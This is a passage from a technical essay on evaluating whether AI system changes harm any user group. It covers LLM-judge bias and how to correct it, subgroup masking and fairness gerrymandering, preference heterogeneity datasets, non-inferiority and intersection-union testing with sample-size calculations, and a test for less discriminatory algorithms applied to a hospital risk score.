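| KGRec, strict criteria | 50.1 | 56.0 |
| Goodreads, minimal prompt | 70.0 | 75.0 |
| Goodreads, structured prompt | 69.3 | 69.7 |
| Goodreads, strict criteria | 68.3 | 67.3 |

No prompt or judge comes close to reversing the Goodreads result. On KGRec, the gain almost disappears when GPT-OSS-120B judges with the strict-criteria prompt, although the same prompt gives P-GRPO its best result with the other judge.

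Wang and colleagues report this check only for all clusters together, but the overall figure limits what can have happened in each one. If KGRec's ten clusters counted equally and none was below 50%, an average of 50.1% would mean that none could be above 51%. So under strict criteria, P-GRPO either made hardly any difference to any cluster or lost in at least one. Whether every cluster gained on KGRec may depend on the prompt.

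The two judges agreed moderately on individual cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.52 on KGRec and 0.46 on Goodreads. Other studies find similar levels. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), for example, judges given various user personas agreed 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.39. This agreement shows that the verdicts are not random, but two judges that both score bullet points higher will agree and may both be wrong about what the group prefers.

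Adding more judges does not remove errors they share. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in chatbot answers, had eight judges choose between the first answer, the second and a tie, then took the majority vote. The vote matched human labels only about half the time, and one small model trained on human preferences did better.

A second judge can confirm the direction of a difference more reliably than its size. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) used three judges to detect answers that agree with the user inappropriately. Given the same answers, the judges flagged between 30.6% and 42.1% of them, but all three agreed on whether the preferred or rejected answers had more of the problem. Such agreement makes a large gain or loss more credible, but it helps less in deciding whether a group lost two points or none.

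Better instructions can improve a judge, though not always by much. Soumik combined reasoning, a scoring guide and a second reading with the answers swapped. This raised agreement with people by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small enough to be due to chance. The best combination agreed with people 71% of the time, with ties allowed.

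### Correcting the win rate with human labels

If researchers know $s$ and $c$, they can reverse the formula and recover the true win rate:

$$w = \frac{\text{observed} + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, turn this into a procedure, which for a single group would work as follows:

1. Ask members of the group to choose between the answers in a sample of comparisons.
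2. Run the judge on the same sample, and estimate $s$ and $c$ from how often it agrees with them.
3. Run the judge on a much larger set of comparisons to get the observed win rate.
4. Apply the correction, and calculate a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the sample and the larger set.

In the first example, the new system's observed win rate was 59.25% before rounding. Using the right error rates, 0.95 and 0.70, the correction gives the true 45%. If the researchers had estimated the error rates only on the old system's answers, they would have used 0.85 for both and gotten 63%, which is further from the truth than the raw figure.

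This happened in Fiedler's biology test. The raw verdicts put Gemma 3 12B about 12 points behind when it was 4.8 points ahead. Using one set of error rates for both models increased the apparent deficit to 33.0 points with one judge and 21.8 with the other. Fiedler compared models, not groups of people, but the same arithmetic applies if a judge is more accurate for one group than another. Researchers therefore need labels from each group for each system they compare.

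Correcting an LLM judge's verdicts can give a less precise estimate than not using the judge at all. In the first example, 200 human choices would give a corrected win rate of 45% with a margin of error of about eight points, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Counting those 200 choices alone would give a margin of about seven points. When the true win rate is near 50% and the judge is equally accurate in both directions, Lee and colleagues' formula implies that the judge must agree with people more than 85% of the time for the corrected estimate to be more precise than a plain count. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although one was on an easier benchmark. The personalised judges that Dong and colleagues tested on conversations and surveys were well short of 85%, so researchers with a limited budget would learn more by asking the people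 themselves.

A method called prediction-powered inference wastes less of the human data. It starts from the win rate in the human choices and adjusts it:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{all}} - \hat{p}_{\text{sample}}).$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the win rate according to people, and the two $\hat{p}$ terms are the win rates according to the judge, on all comparisons and on the sample that people labelled. A poor judge gets a $\lambda$ near zero, so the estimate relies mostly on the human choices. This was the best method Fiedler tried. In the biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

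The human labels can also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that errors in the labels pass into the estimates of $s$ and $c$, which then describe agreement with the annotators instead of the truth. Labels from people outside the group would cause the same problem. If college graduates guess what less-educated users prefer, the correction will make the judge's win rate match the graduates' guesses.

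### Judges calibrated for many kinds of comparison

*A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE* (2026) corrects individual verdicts instead of the final win rate. Its method, CaLLM, starts with the judge's stated confidence that people would prefer the first answer. The judge is calibrated if its confidence matches how often people prefer that answer. Multicalibration requires this within each of many overlapping sets of comparisons, such as those where the first answer is longer and those where it comes from the judge's own model family.

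CaLLM learns the corrections from comparisons that people have already judged. It can automatically find sets of comparisons with systematic errors, using a numerical summary of the difference between the two answers. On five datasets, it reduced the largest calibration error by a median of 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Agreement with people rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. Specifying which comparisons to check for length bias reduced that error by a further 32% on average.

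The groups in these tests are kinds of answer pairs. A developer could also add groups of people by recording who made each choice and requiring calibration within each group. No result yet shows how well this would work. The guarantees weaken for rare groups, and CaLLM may not protect a group that is missing from the data, so small minorities would again need many more labels than a typical dataset contains.

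Pooling everyone's choices could introduce a bias. Suppose 80% of the labels come from people who choose the longer answer 30% of the time, and 20% from people who choose it 90% of the time. A judge calibrated on the pooled labels would predict that people choose the longer answer 42% of the time. It would have no length bias on average, but its prediction would be 48 percentage points too low for the minority and 12 too high for the majority.

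Feuer and colleagues measure how much a judge's scores move when only the formatting changes, then compress the scores and add random noise until such changes are unlikely to matter. The adjusted scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the originals, depending on the judge and the bias. The adjustment stops researchers from reading too much into small differences, but it does not bring the scores closer to what a group prefers, and it would make a small real loss harder to see.

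## How the choice of groups hides people who lost

Suppose a group has 800 members. A new system raises the outcome of 600 of them by 2 points and lowers the outcome of the other 200 by 3. The group's average change is

$$\frac{600 \times 2 - 200 \times 3}{800} = 0.75.$$

A paper that reports one figure for this group will show a gain, even with a perfect judge. But a quarter of the members are worse off, and readers will learn this only if the researchers group people differently.

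### Merging, splitting and reweighting

If the 200 people who lost are all over 60, reporting the results by age turns a true claim of Pareto improvement into a false one. A group's average change is the average of its subgroups' changes, weighted by size:

$$\Delta_G = \sum_s \frac{n_s}{n_G}\,\Delta_s.$$

If no subgroup lost, then no group made by merging those subgroups lost either. But a merged group can show no loss even when one of its subgroups lost.

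The average also depends on how people are weighted. In the example, the average gain becomes a loss once the people who lose make up more than 40% of the group. If they are 25% of the test sample but 45% of actual users, the sample shows an average gain of 0.75 points while users lose 0.25 on average. Population shares are not always the best weights, though. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the spread of opinion in a population by combining simulated demographic groups. Equal weights worked best overall, partly because the estimates were worse for the groups with the largest weights.

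In Simpson's paradox, every subgroup's score moves one way and the combined score moves the other. This cannot happen to an average score when researchers test the same people on the same prompts under both systems, because each subgroup's weight stays fixed. It can happen when the subgroups' shares of the test change. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 78% for beginners and from 60% to 58% for experts, while the share of beginners rises from 50% to 80%. Overall accuracy rises from 70% to 74%, although both subgroups lost accuracy. The paradox can also occur with a fixed set of people if the measure's denominator depends on the system, as it does for precision and for win rates that leave out ties.

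### Four ways to make groups

The words "the group did not lose" mean different things depending on how the researchers made the groups.

| Source of the groups | What "the group did not lose" means | Whose loss can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Labels people give themselves | People with this label did at least as well on average | Members who differ from the rest in some unrecorded way |
| Labels a model guesses | People the model put under this label did at least as well on average | Members of the real group, if the model mixes them with others |
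| Clusters learned from preferences | People whose past choices fit this pattern did at least as well on average | People whose tastes fit no cluster |
| Descriptions in a prompt | A simulated member rated the answers at least as highly | Any real member, since none took part |

When group labels are guessed, some people who gained can be counted in the group that lost, which makes its average loss look smaller. Suppose the 200 people who lost an average of 3 points belong to one ethnic group, the 600 who gained an average of 2 belong to another, and a model guesses ethnicity from names. If the model is right for 80% of each group, the smaller group appears to lose only 0.86 points on average. If it is right for 65%, the smaller group appears to gain 0.09. *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness* (Martinez, Bertran and colleagues, 2021) also cites evidence that fairness methods based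 on guessed labels can make disparities worse.

The way a prompt signals a user's group can affect a model's answers more than the group itself does. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared how language models changed their answers when a prompt signalled the user's race. With the same kind of cue, the changes for Black and White users were very similar, with a correlation of about 0.98. When the same race was signalled in different ways, such as by a name or an explicit description, the correlation was only about 0.66. A result for "Black users" may therefore depend on how the researcher wrote the prompt.

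Detailed profiles of real people do not solve the problem. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o simulate 530 people who had compared four chatbots. The simulated users ranked the chatbots in roughly the right order overall, but they predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own repeated judgements did.

### Clusters fitted to the test data

Clustering methods such as the one in MaxMin-RLHF put each annotator in the cluster whose reward model best fits that person's choices. If researchers then use the same choices to measure how well each cluster is doing, the result will overstate how well the method works.

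Suppose an annotator makes ten choices by tossing a coin. Any reward model will predict half of them on average. But if the annotator joins whichever of two clusters has the reward model that fits those choices better, and the two models are unrelated, the chosen model will have predicted about 59% of them on average. With five clusters, the figure is about 68%. The cluster seems to serve the annotator well even though nothing has been learned about the annotator's tastes.

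Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found a large effect of this kind in LoRe, a method that gives each user a personal mixture of shared reward functions. LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices it was trained on but only about 61% of new ones. The general reward model it started from predicted 64% of the new choices, so personalisation made these predictions worse.

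Researchers can avoid this by using some of each person's choices to assign them to a cluster and the rest to measure outcomes. They should also report results for groups that the method did not create. The method assigns everyone to a cluster, even people whose tastes match none, and the cluster's average may hide the poor fit.

### Fairness gerrymandering

Reporting results separately by several attributes may still miss a loss. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical population divided evenly by race and sex, and a classifier that approves only Black men and white women. It approves half of all men, half of all women, half of all Black people and half of all white people. Anyone who checks race and sex separately will find equal approval rates, although the classifier rejects every Black woman and every white man.

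The choice of groups can hide people who lost even when nobody intends it to. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) trained a model to screen for sleep apnea, first without patients' sex and age and then with them. The table shows the share of patients in the training data that each version misclassified.

| Group | Patients | Error without sex and age (%) | Error with sex and age (%) |
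|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1 | 26.8 |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9 | 26.7 |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3 | 29.1 |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4 | 15.2 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3 | 21.9 |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0 | 8.2 |

Merging these rows by sex gives a gain of about 1.2 points for women and 0.7 for men. Merging them by age gives gains of 4.2 points for the youngest patients and 0.6 for each of the two older groups. A paper that reported results separately by sex and by age would therefore show five gains and no losses. But error rose by 2.6 points for women over 60 and by 2.8 for men under 30. These losses total only four or five patients, but Suriyakumar and colleagues report that the effects also appear in test data.

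Letting a model use group membership removes the conflict between groups only if the model can apply a different rule to each one. This model could only add an adjustment for sex to an adjustment for age band. In an invented example from the same paper, such adjustments cut total errors from 50 to 24, but all 24 errors were on young women whom the simpler model had classified correctly.

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested this common way of adding group attributes on six clinical datasets. In four of them, they report that at least one group would have had a lower error, by a statistically significant margin, with the simpler model or with another group's predictions. The count of four is less certain than the individual losses, because they state their test's hypotheses backwards and use a lenient 10% threshold.

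They also predicted deaths among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury. Adding sex and race reduced test error by 1.4 points overall and by 8.1 points for white men, but increased it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men of other races. A hospital that asked for patients' race to improve its predictions would therefore predict less accurately for these last two groups.

The hospital could go back to the simpler model for any group that did better with it. The other groups would keep their gains, so the change would be a Pareto improvement over the simpler model, at least on the data used to make the choice. For Black men, a model trained only on their own records did even better than the simpler model. The hospital would need new data to confirm either choice.

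### Searching for the subgroup that does worst

With 18 yes-or-no attributes there are 262,144 possible combinations, too many to list in a paper. Kearns and colleagues therefore built a program that searches for the worst-treated subgroup. They measure a subgroup's unfairness by

$$\gamma_g = P(\text{in } g,\ y=0) \times \left|FP - FP_g\right|.$$

The first factor is the share of all cases that belong to the subgroup and are truly negative. The second is the difference between the overall false-positive rate and the subgroup's own. Training then alternates between two steps:

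1. An auditing program looks for the subgroup with the largest $\gamma_g$.
2. A learning program retrains the classifier, with a penalty for unfairness to each subgroup found so far.

They tried this on records of 1,994 US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. The 18 protected attributes described each community's racial make-up and related facts, so the members of a subgroup here are communities. The ordinary classifier had an error of 12% and an unfairness of about 0.026, equivalent to a 26-point gap in false-positive rates for a subgroup with a tenth of the cases. In a follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) reduced the unfairness to less than 0.005, while error rose to 16%.

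The follow-up also tested whether equalising false-positive rates for one attribute at a time is enough to make classifiers fair to subgroups. On three of four datasets, classifiers trained that way were much less fair to subgroups than those trained with the search. On the fourth, a set of law school records, fairness on single attributes also produced subgroup fairness. Gerrymandering is therefore a practical problem, but its size depends on the data.

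Unless a widely held assumption in computer science is wrong, no efficient program can be certain to find the worst subgroup in every dataset, so a clean audit does not prove that no subgroup suffers. To check their program, Kearns and colleagues examined 400 subgroups one by one, each defined by only two attributes. At the start of training, 61% had an unfairness above 0.02, and after training none exceeded 0.0028. These results come from the data used for training. The measure also gives small subgroups little weight, since an unfairness of 0.005 permits a 50-percentage-point gap for a subgroup with 1% of the cases.

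People can also lose when false-positive rates are equal across groups. If overall error rises from 12% to 16% on the same communities, accuracy must have fallen for at least one group, no matter how we divide the communities.

### Protecting many groups at once

Multi-group learning aims directly at preventing losses. It seeks one model $f$ that does almost as well for each of many overlapping groups as the best model in some comparison set $H$ does for that group:

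$$R_g(f) \le \min_{h \in H} R_g(h) + \varepsilon_g \quad \text{for every group } g.$$

Here $R_g$ is the group's error, and $\varepsilon_g$ is a tolerance that is larger for groups with less data. If the baseline is in $H$, no group's error can exceed its baseline level by more than $\varepsilon_g$. The tolerance works as a non-inferiority margin, but it may be too wide to be reassuring for a small group.

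One model can work well for so many groups because its inputs show which groups each person belongs to. The best prediction for a 70-year-old woman with certain symptoms is the same whether we count her among women or among people over 60.

Martinez and colleagues removed this restriction. Their method, Blind Pareto Fairness, protects every possible group above a minimum size, including groups that depend on how people's outcomes turn out. The developer specifies only the minimum size, as a share of the population. The method repeatedly gives more weight to the cases the model handles worst, up to that share, and retrains the model. All other cases keep a small weight so that the model does not become needlessly bad for them.

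Protection for small groups comes at a high price. Suppose the best possible model predicts people's incomes correctly 85% of the time, whatever their features. Take the 15% of people whose incomes defy the prediction, and add an equal number of people with the same features whose incomes match it. In this group, which is 30% of the population, features say nothing about income, and no model can do better than guessing. Martinez and colleagues prove that, for standard measures of loss, the method produces a uniform guess for everyone once the minimum size falls to

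$$\rho^* = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\min(p,\,1-p)\right],$$

where $p$ is the probability of a "yes" given a person's features. The effect is visible in their results on census incomes. The table shows accuracy by ethnic group, which the method did not use as a protected grouping.

| Minimum group size | White (%) | Black (%) | Asian or Pacific Islander (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 80.2 | 88.0 | 79.1 | 86.9 |
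| 35% | 65.0 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 68.5 |
| 15% | 52.3 | 52.5 | 51.0 | 53.5 |

Protecting every possible group of 15% made the model worse for all four ethnic groups, leaving it little better than chance. A large minimum size is more useful, for example when a developer has no demographic data and worries about a sizable group that nobody has identified.

### How much people differ within and between groups

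If members of a group want much the same things, the group's average describes most of them well. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of 21 language models from 1,500 people in 75 countries, along with details about the participants. Preferences differed by region. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia. But rankings also varied a lot between random samples of 100 people, so some of these regional differences may be due to chance.

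No model came close to pleasing everyone. In the representative US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a person's favourite among the four on offer. *PEARL* (2026) reanalysed the ratings, which run from 1 to 100, and found that for every model, users' average ratings had a standard deviation above 13. Some of this spread must come from people using the scale differently or rating a model only a few times.

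PRISM also has a realistic example of an average that hides a loss. Kirk and colleagues simulated a procedure in which 100 people choose a model for the whole US sample. When all 100 were white, the average rating across the population tended to be higher than when they were a representative mix, but non-white participants were worse off.

Whether researchers notice a difference between groups can depend on which demographic attribute they choose. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) collected comparisons of 28 models from 23,404 people in the US and UK for *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model ranked first among Americans under 35 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Researchers who reported results only by ethnicity could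 miss the larger differences between age groups.

People also differ widely within each country. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It offered them answers that reflected either traditional or secular values and stressed either security or self-expression. In all five countries, a substantial share of people favoured each combination. An average for "Indian users" or "American users" therefore includes people who want opposite things.

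Many test sets would not reveal this because their answers are too alike. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers independently from one model, only 15% of these groups of four included an answer with traditional values. Asking for four answers with diverse values raised the share to 60%. If a test compares two secular answers, religious users may seem to have no preference even though neither answer is what they want.

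They used the second method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see how much members of a group disagree about one question. In *PRISM*, usually only one person judged the answers to each prompt, so differences in taste are hard to separate from differences in what people asked.

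Yet researchers have found it hard to use individual differences. In the PRISM-X experiment, people liked a model fine-tuned on everyone's pooled ratings almost as much as one adapted to their own. Eldagla and colleagues found that adding personal terms to a shared reward model gave no reliable gain in PRISM or Community Alignment. When they added a strong artificial preference to the PRISM data, their method detected it, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method could still have missed weaker preferences, especially as the median person in PRISM made only 19 comparisons.

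These findings suggest that much of the visible disagreement is either noise or too subtle to learn from a few dozen choices, but they do not show that people are alike. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) points out that a model that gives each group a single answer treats all disagreement inside the group as noise. Some of that disagreement may in fact be noise.

### When every person is a group

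If groups are split until each contains one person, a Pareto improvement must leave every person at least as well off. Almost no change to a widely used system does that. For example, if each of 1,000 people independently had a 99% chance of not losing, the chance that nobody lost would be about one in 23,000.

If every possible group counts, any change that hurts someone also hurts a group, because the people who lost are themselves a group. Kearns and colleagues similarly note that the people a classifier gets wrong form a group, so any imperfect classifier is unfair to some group. The claim that no group lost is therefore meaningful only if the researchers limit which groups count, preferably before they see the results.

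Evaluators have good reasons to stop at coarser groups. Estimates for individuals are usually too noisy to show who lost. Race, sex and age also matter in law and have a history of discrimination, so a loss concentrated in one of these groups may compound older disadvantages. But evaluators who stop there accept unseen losses among people who share something that nobody recorded, such as a dialect or a rare disability. If they set a minimum group size, they also accept losses in smaller groups, and if they search only simple combinations of attributes, they accept losses that no such combination describes.

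The group's average gain of 0.75 points in the opening example is also the expected gain of a member who does not know whether they will be among the 200 who lose. If the losses fall on different people each day, everyone may gain over a year, and the average describes their prospects well. But if the same 200 people lose every time, they have no reason to accept their losses. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by measuring the same people repeatedly.

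Evaluators who have data on individual members can report the share of each group that lost and by how much, next to the group's average. They should estimate that share from repeated measurements, because a single noisy comparison would show about half the members losing even if nothing had changed for anyone.

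## Testing the claim that no group lost

Chance also affects the average for a whole group, especially in a small test. Suppose a group's win rate against a fixed opponent is 57% on 50 prompts, from 28 wins, 21 losses and a tie. The standard error, which is the typical distance between such a result and the true win rate, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{50}} \approx 0.07,$$

or seven percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 14 points either way, so the true win rate could plausibly be anything from 43% to 71%.

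Suppose the old system also scored 57%, on a different 50 prompts. The measured change is zero, but its standard error is about ten points because both results are uncertain. The confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 19.

An ordinary significance test would find no significant loss here, but that is weak evidence that there was none. If the new system had really lowered the win rate by ten points, a test of this size would have detected the loss only about one time in six. In an ordinary test, researchers assume no change unless the data strongly contradict that assumption, so the fewer prompts they use (50 in the main MaxMin-RLHF experiment), the easier it is to report that no group lost significantly.

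### Ruling out a loss

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers first choose a non-inferiority margin, $\varepsilon$. They then assume that the group lost at least that much:

$$H_0:\; U_g(m) \le U_g(m_0) - \varepsilon.$$

Evaluators can say that the group did not lose only if the data reject the assumption that it lost $\varepsilon$ or more. This requires the whole confidence interval for the change to lie above $-\varepsilon$. The table shows how the two kinds of test can disagree when the margin $\varepsilon$ is two points.

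| 95% interval for the change | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| −19 to +19 | No significant loss | Fails |
| −1.5 to +1.0 | No significant loss | Passes |
| −1.8 to −0.4 | Significant loss | Passes |
| −6.0 to −1.0 | Significant loss | Fails |

In the third row, the group almost certainly lost something, but less than two points. Whether that counts as no loss is a value judgement, and the group's own members are well placed to make it. Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results, since a wide enough one would excuse any loss. Failing the test does not show that the group lost. In the first row, for example, there are too few data to tell whether it did.

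### How many prompts it takes

The power of a test is its chance of succeeding when the claim is true. If researchers test the two systems on separate sets of prompts, each system needs about

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\left[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{\varepsilon^2}$$

prompts from the group. Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the true win rates of the old and new systems. The value of $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 if researchers accept a 5% chance of passing a system whose loss equals the margin, and $z_\beta$ is 0.842 for 80% power.

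If both true win rates are 57%, ruling out a two-point loss takes about 7,600 prompts per system, and ruling out a five-point loss takes about 1,200. Lowering the chance of a false pass to 2.5%, to match the 95% intervals in the table, raises the two-point figure to about 9,600.

These figures assume the new system is exactly as good as the old one for the group. If it is really one point better, about 3,400 prompts are enough. If it is one point worse, which is still within the two-point margin, the test needs about 30,000.

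Testing both systems on the same prompts can reduce these numbers a lot. Some prompts are easy for both systems and some are hard for both, and pairing removes this shared variation. If we ignore ties, what matters is the share $D$ of prompts on which one system beats the opponent and the other does not. When the true win rates are equal, the number of prompts is about

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\, D}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

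Two systems with unrelated results and win rates of 57% would differ on 49% of prompts, so the test would again need 7,600 prompts. If they differ on 25%, about 3,900 are enough, and if they differ on 10%, about 1,500. A lightly retrained model often gives much the same answers as before, so pairing should work well for it. Researchers get this benefit only if they analyse the difference on each prompt, because treating paired results as two separate samples makes the interval too wide.

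### Every group has to pass

The claim that no group lost is false if even one group did, so researchers have to run a non-inferiority test for each group, and every group has to pass. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

Researchers who run many tests usually need a stricter standard for each, because one may succeed by luck, but an intersection-union test doesn't need this correction because every group must pass. Suppose the margin is two points and one group lost exactly two points. Researchers would wrongly conclude that every group lost less than the margin only if that group passed by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other groups there are.

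The drawback is that the test misses many real improvements. If no group lost, and each of four independent groups has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all four pass is

$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41.$$

With ten groups, the chance that all the tests succeed is 11%. To have an 80% chance of success with four groups, each group needs a power of about 95%, which raises the number of prompts per system from 7,600 to about 12,900 for every group. The joint chance is higher if the groups' results tend to rise and fall together, as they may when all groups use the same prompts.

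A Pareto improvement also requires that at least one group gained. If researchers name that group in advance, one ordinary test is enough. If they instead pick whichever of four independent groups appears to gain most, they have about a 19% chance of finding a statistically significant gain at the 5% level even when no group really gained. Testing each group at the 1.25% level keeps that chance at about 5%.

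The smallest group usually limits what the researchers can show. Suppose they test each system on 20,000 separate prompts, drawn in proportion to the population, and one group makes up 2% of it. That group has 400 prompts per system and only a 14% chance of passing with a two-point margin, so the chance that every group passes is at most 14%, however many prompts the other groups have. With 400 prompts, the smallest loss the researchers can rule out with 80% power is 8.7 points.

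The best remedy is to oversample the small group. Researchers could also give it a wider margin, but they would then be promising less to the people a typical system already serves worst. If neither is possible, they should report the result for that group as inconclusive.

### How many human judgments are enough

Researchers who pay people to compare answers can seldom afford thousands of judgments per group. Lee calculated how many it takes just to detect that people prefer one model to another. Let $\delta$ be the distance between the true win rate and 50%, with ties left out. An ordinary test at the 5% level with 90% power needs about

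$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

judgments. For a win rate of 57%, that is about 540. With 50 judgments, researchers would detect a preference of this size only 17% of the time.

The rule also works for a non-inferiority test that compares the new system directly with the old one. Suppose a group has no real preference between them, and researchers want to show that its win rate for the new system is above 48%. With $\delta = 0.02$, the test needs about 6,600 judgments for 90% power and a 2.5% risk of a false pass.

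On Chatbot Arena, 34 pairs of models had at least 200 decisive votes each. In six of them (17.6%), the win rate was within ten points of 50%. Their median distance from 50% was 7.2 points, which takes about 500 votes to detect. Lee also found close contests in 14.2% of comparisons between image generators and 41% of pairs of coding models. Those shares are less reliable because they include comparisons with as few as ten votes, where the standard error is about 16 points.

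Ties make small differences look smaller still. For the pair at the tenth percentile, the distance from 50% was 13.3 points with ties left out, 10.5 with each tie as half a win, and 9.3 with every tie counted against one of the models. By the rule, the number of judgments needed would double from about 150 to 300. (Lee's own figures for this check are about a quarter higher, but they double as well.)

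Part of this increase comes from how the rule treats ties. Counting ties as half a win shrinks the difference, but it also makes the results less variable, which the rule doesn't account for. Suppose 20% of comparisons end in a tie and the win rate in the rest is 60%. With ties left out, the rule gives 263 decisive judgments, which would require collecting 329 comparisons. With ties counted as half a win, the rule gives 411 comparisons, but the correct number is again 329. The two conventions therefore require about the same number of comparisons. Ties increase that number under either convention, so a budget should allow for them.

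Lee suggests a pilot study of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate $\delta$ before choosing the sample size. In one example, a 56% win rate in a pilot of 50 leads to a required sample of 731 judgments. But with a pilot that small, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 70%, so the 731 is little more than a guess. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem because researchers can base its sample size on the margin, which they choose themselves.

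Lee also considers how to divide a fixed budget among types of prompt when the goal is to detect an overall preference for one model. If that preference is spread over many types, no method improves much on sampling each type in proportion to how often it occurs. But proportional sampling would be a poor choice for testing a claim about every group, because the smallest group would get the fewest judgments and would probably fail the test.

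All these numbers assume independent judgments. If a group is represented by 20 annotators who each judge 50 pairs, one annotator's unusual taste affects 50 results. With a correlation of just 0.05 between judgments by the same person, those 1,000 judgments are as precise as about 290 independent ones. Recruiting more people helps more than asking the same people for more judgments. An error shared by every judgment, which can happen with a single LLM judge, is worse. Lee calculates that detecting a five-point difference takes 1,051 independent judgments, but no number is enough if all the judgments have a correlation of 0.001 with one another.

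### Testing whether an existing algorithm can be improved

So far we have assumed that there is a new system to compare with the old one. A regulator often has only the old system and wants to know whether a better one exists. In US law, a policy that burdens one protected group more than another can be lawful if it serves a legitimate need and no less discriminatory alternative would serve that need equally well. Auerbach and colleagues designed their test to check whether such an alternative exists.

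Let $a_0$ be the algorithm in use and $a_1$ a possible replacement, and call the two groups $r$ and $b$. $U_A$ measures accuracy, and $G$ is the fairness gap, which may be in a different outcome. The replacement is an improvement if it meets three conditions, each with its own margin:

$$U_A^r(a_1) > (1+\Delta_r)\,U_A^r(a_0), \qquad U_A^b(a_1) > (1+\Delta_b)\,U_A^b(a_0), \qquad G(a_1) < (1-\Delta_f)\,G(a_0).$$

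If all three margins are zero, both groups have to become more accurate and the gap has to shrink. A negative $\Delta_r$ or $\Delta_b$ turns that group's condition into a non-inferiority test. If $\Delta_f = 0.5$, the gap has to shrink by more than half.

The test, in the version of January 2025, works as follows:

1. Split the data at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Use the training part to find a promising replacement, by any method.
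3. Check the three conditions on the test part. Each check gives a p-value, which is small when chance is an unlikely explanation for the apparent improvement. This is an intersection-union test, so the p-value for the whole claim is the largest of the three.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 several times with new random splits.
5. Take the median of the resulting p-values. For a test at the 5% level, conclude that the old algorithm can be improved only if the median is below 2.5%.

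Splitting the data matters because a replacement tends to look good on the records that helped to select it. Auerbach and colleagues use the bootstrap to get the p-values. They repeatedly draw people at random from the test part, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and recalculate the results each time. The spread of these results shows how much chance could have affected the original result. With this method, the analyst doesn't have to derive a new standard error for every measure of accuracy or fairness.

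The result of a single split can depend heavily on which people land in which part, so an analyst could keep splitting until a favourable result appeared. Taking the median p-value over several splits makes this harder. In the simplified case of independent p-values, seven splits are enough to make the procedure harder to manipulate this way than a single split at the 5% level.

The halved threshold guards against splits that agree with one another because they use the same data. If no improvement exists, each split has at most a 2.5% chance of a false success, so on average at most 2.5% of the splits succeed. The chance that at least half of the splits succeed is therefore at most 5%, since a higher chance would push the average above 2.5%.

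A positive result shows that an improvement exists, even if the method in step 2 is crude. A negative result is harder to interpret, because no improvement may exist, there may be too little data, or the method may have missed a better algorithm.

### A hospital's algorithm

Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to a commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had studied the same algorithm in 2019. It gave each patient a risk score based on predicted health costs, and the hospital automatically enrolled those above the 97th percentile. The data cover 48,784 patients, of whom 43,202 described themselves as White and 5,582 as Black.

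The replacement predicted how many active chronic illnesses each patient would have in the following year. It used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were 149 facts about each patient, including age, existing illnesses, past costs and medication, but not race. It also enrolled about 3% of patients. Accuracy for a group was the average number of chronic illnesses among its enrolled members, so a higher figure means the programme chose sicker people. Unfairness was the difference between the two groups' averages.

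The researchers used seven half-and-half splits of the patients, with 10,000 bootstrap samples per split. The table gives averages over the seven test halves.

| Average number of chronic illnesses | Hospital's algorithm | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled Black patients | 6.54 | 7.60 |
| Enrolled White patients | 5.13 | 7.35 |
| Gap | 1.41 | 0.25 |

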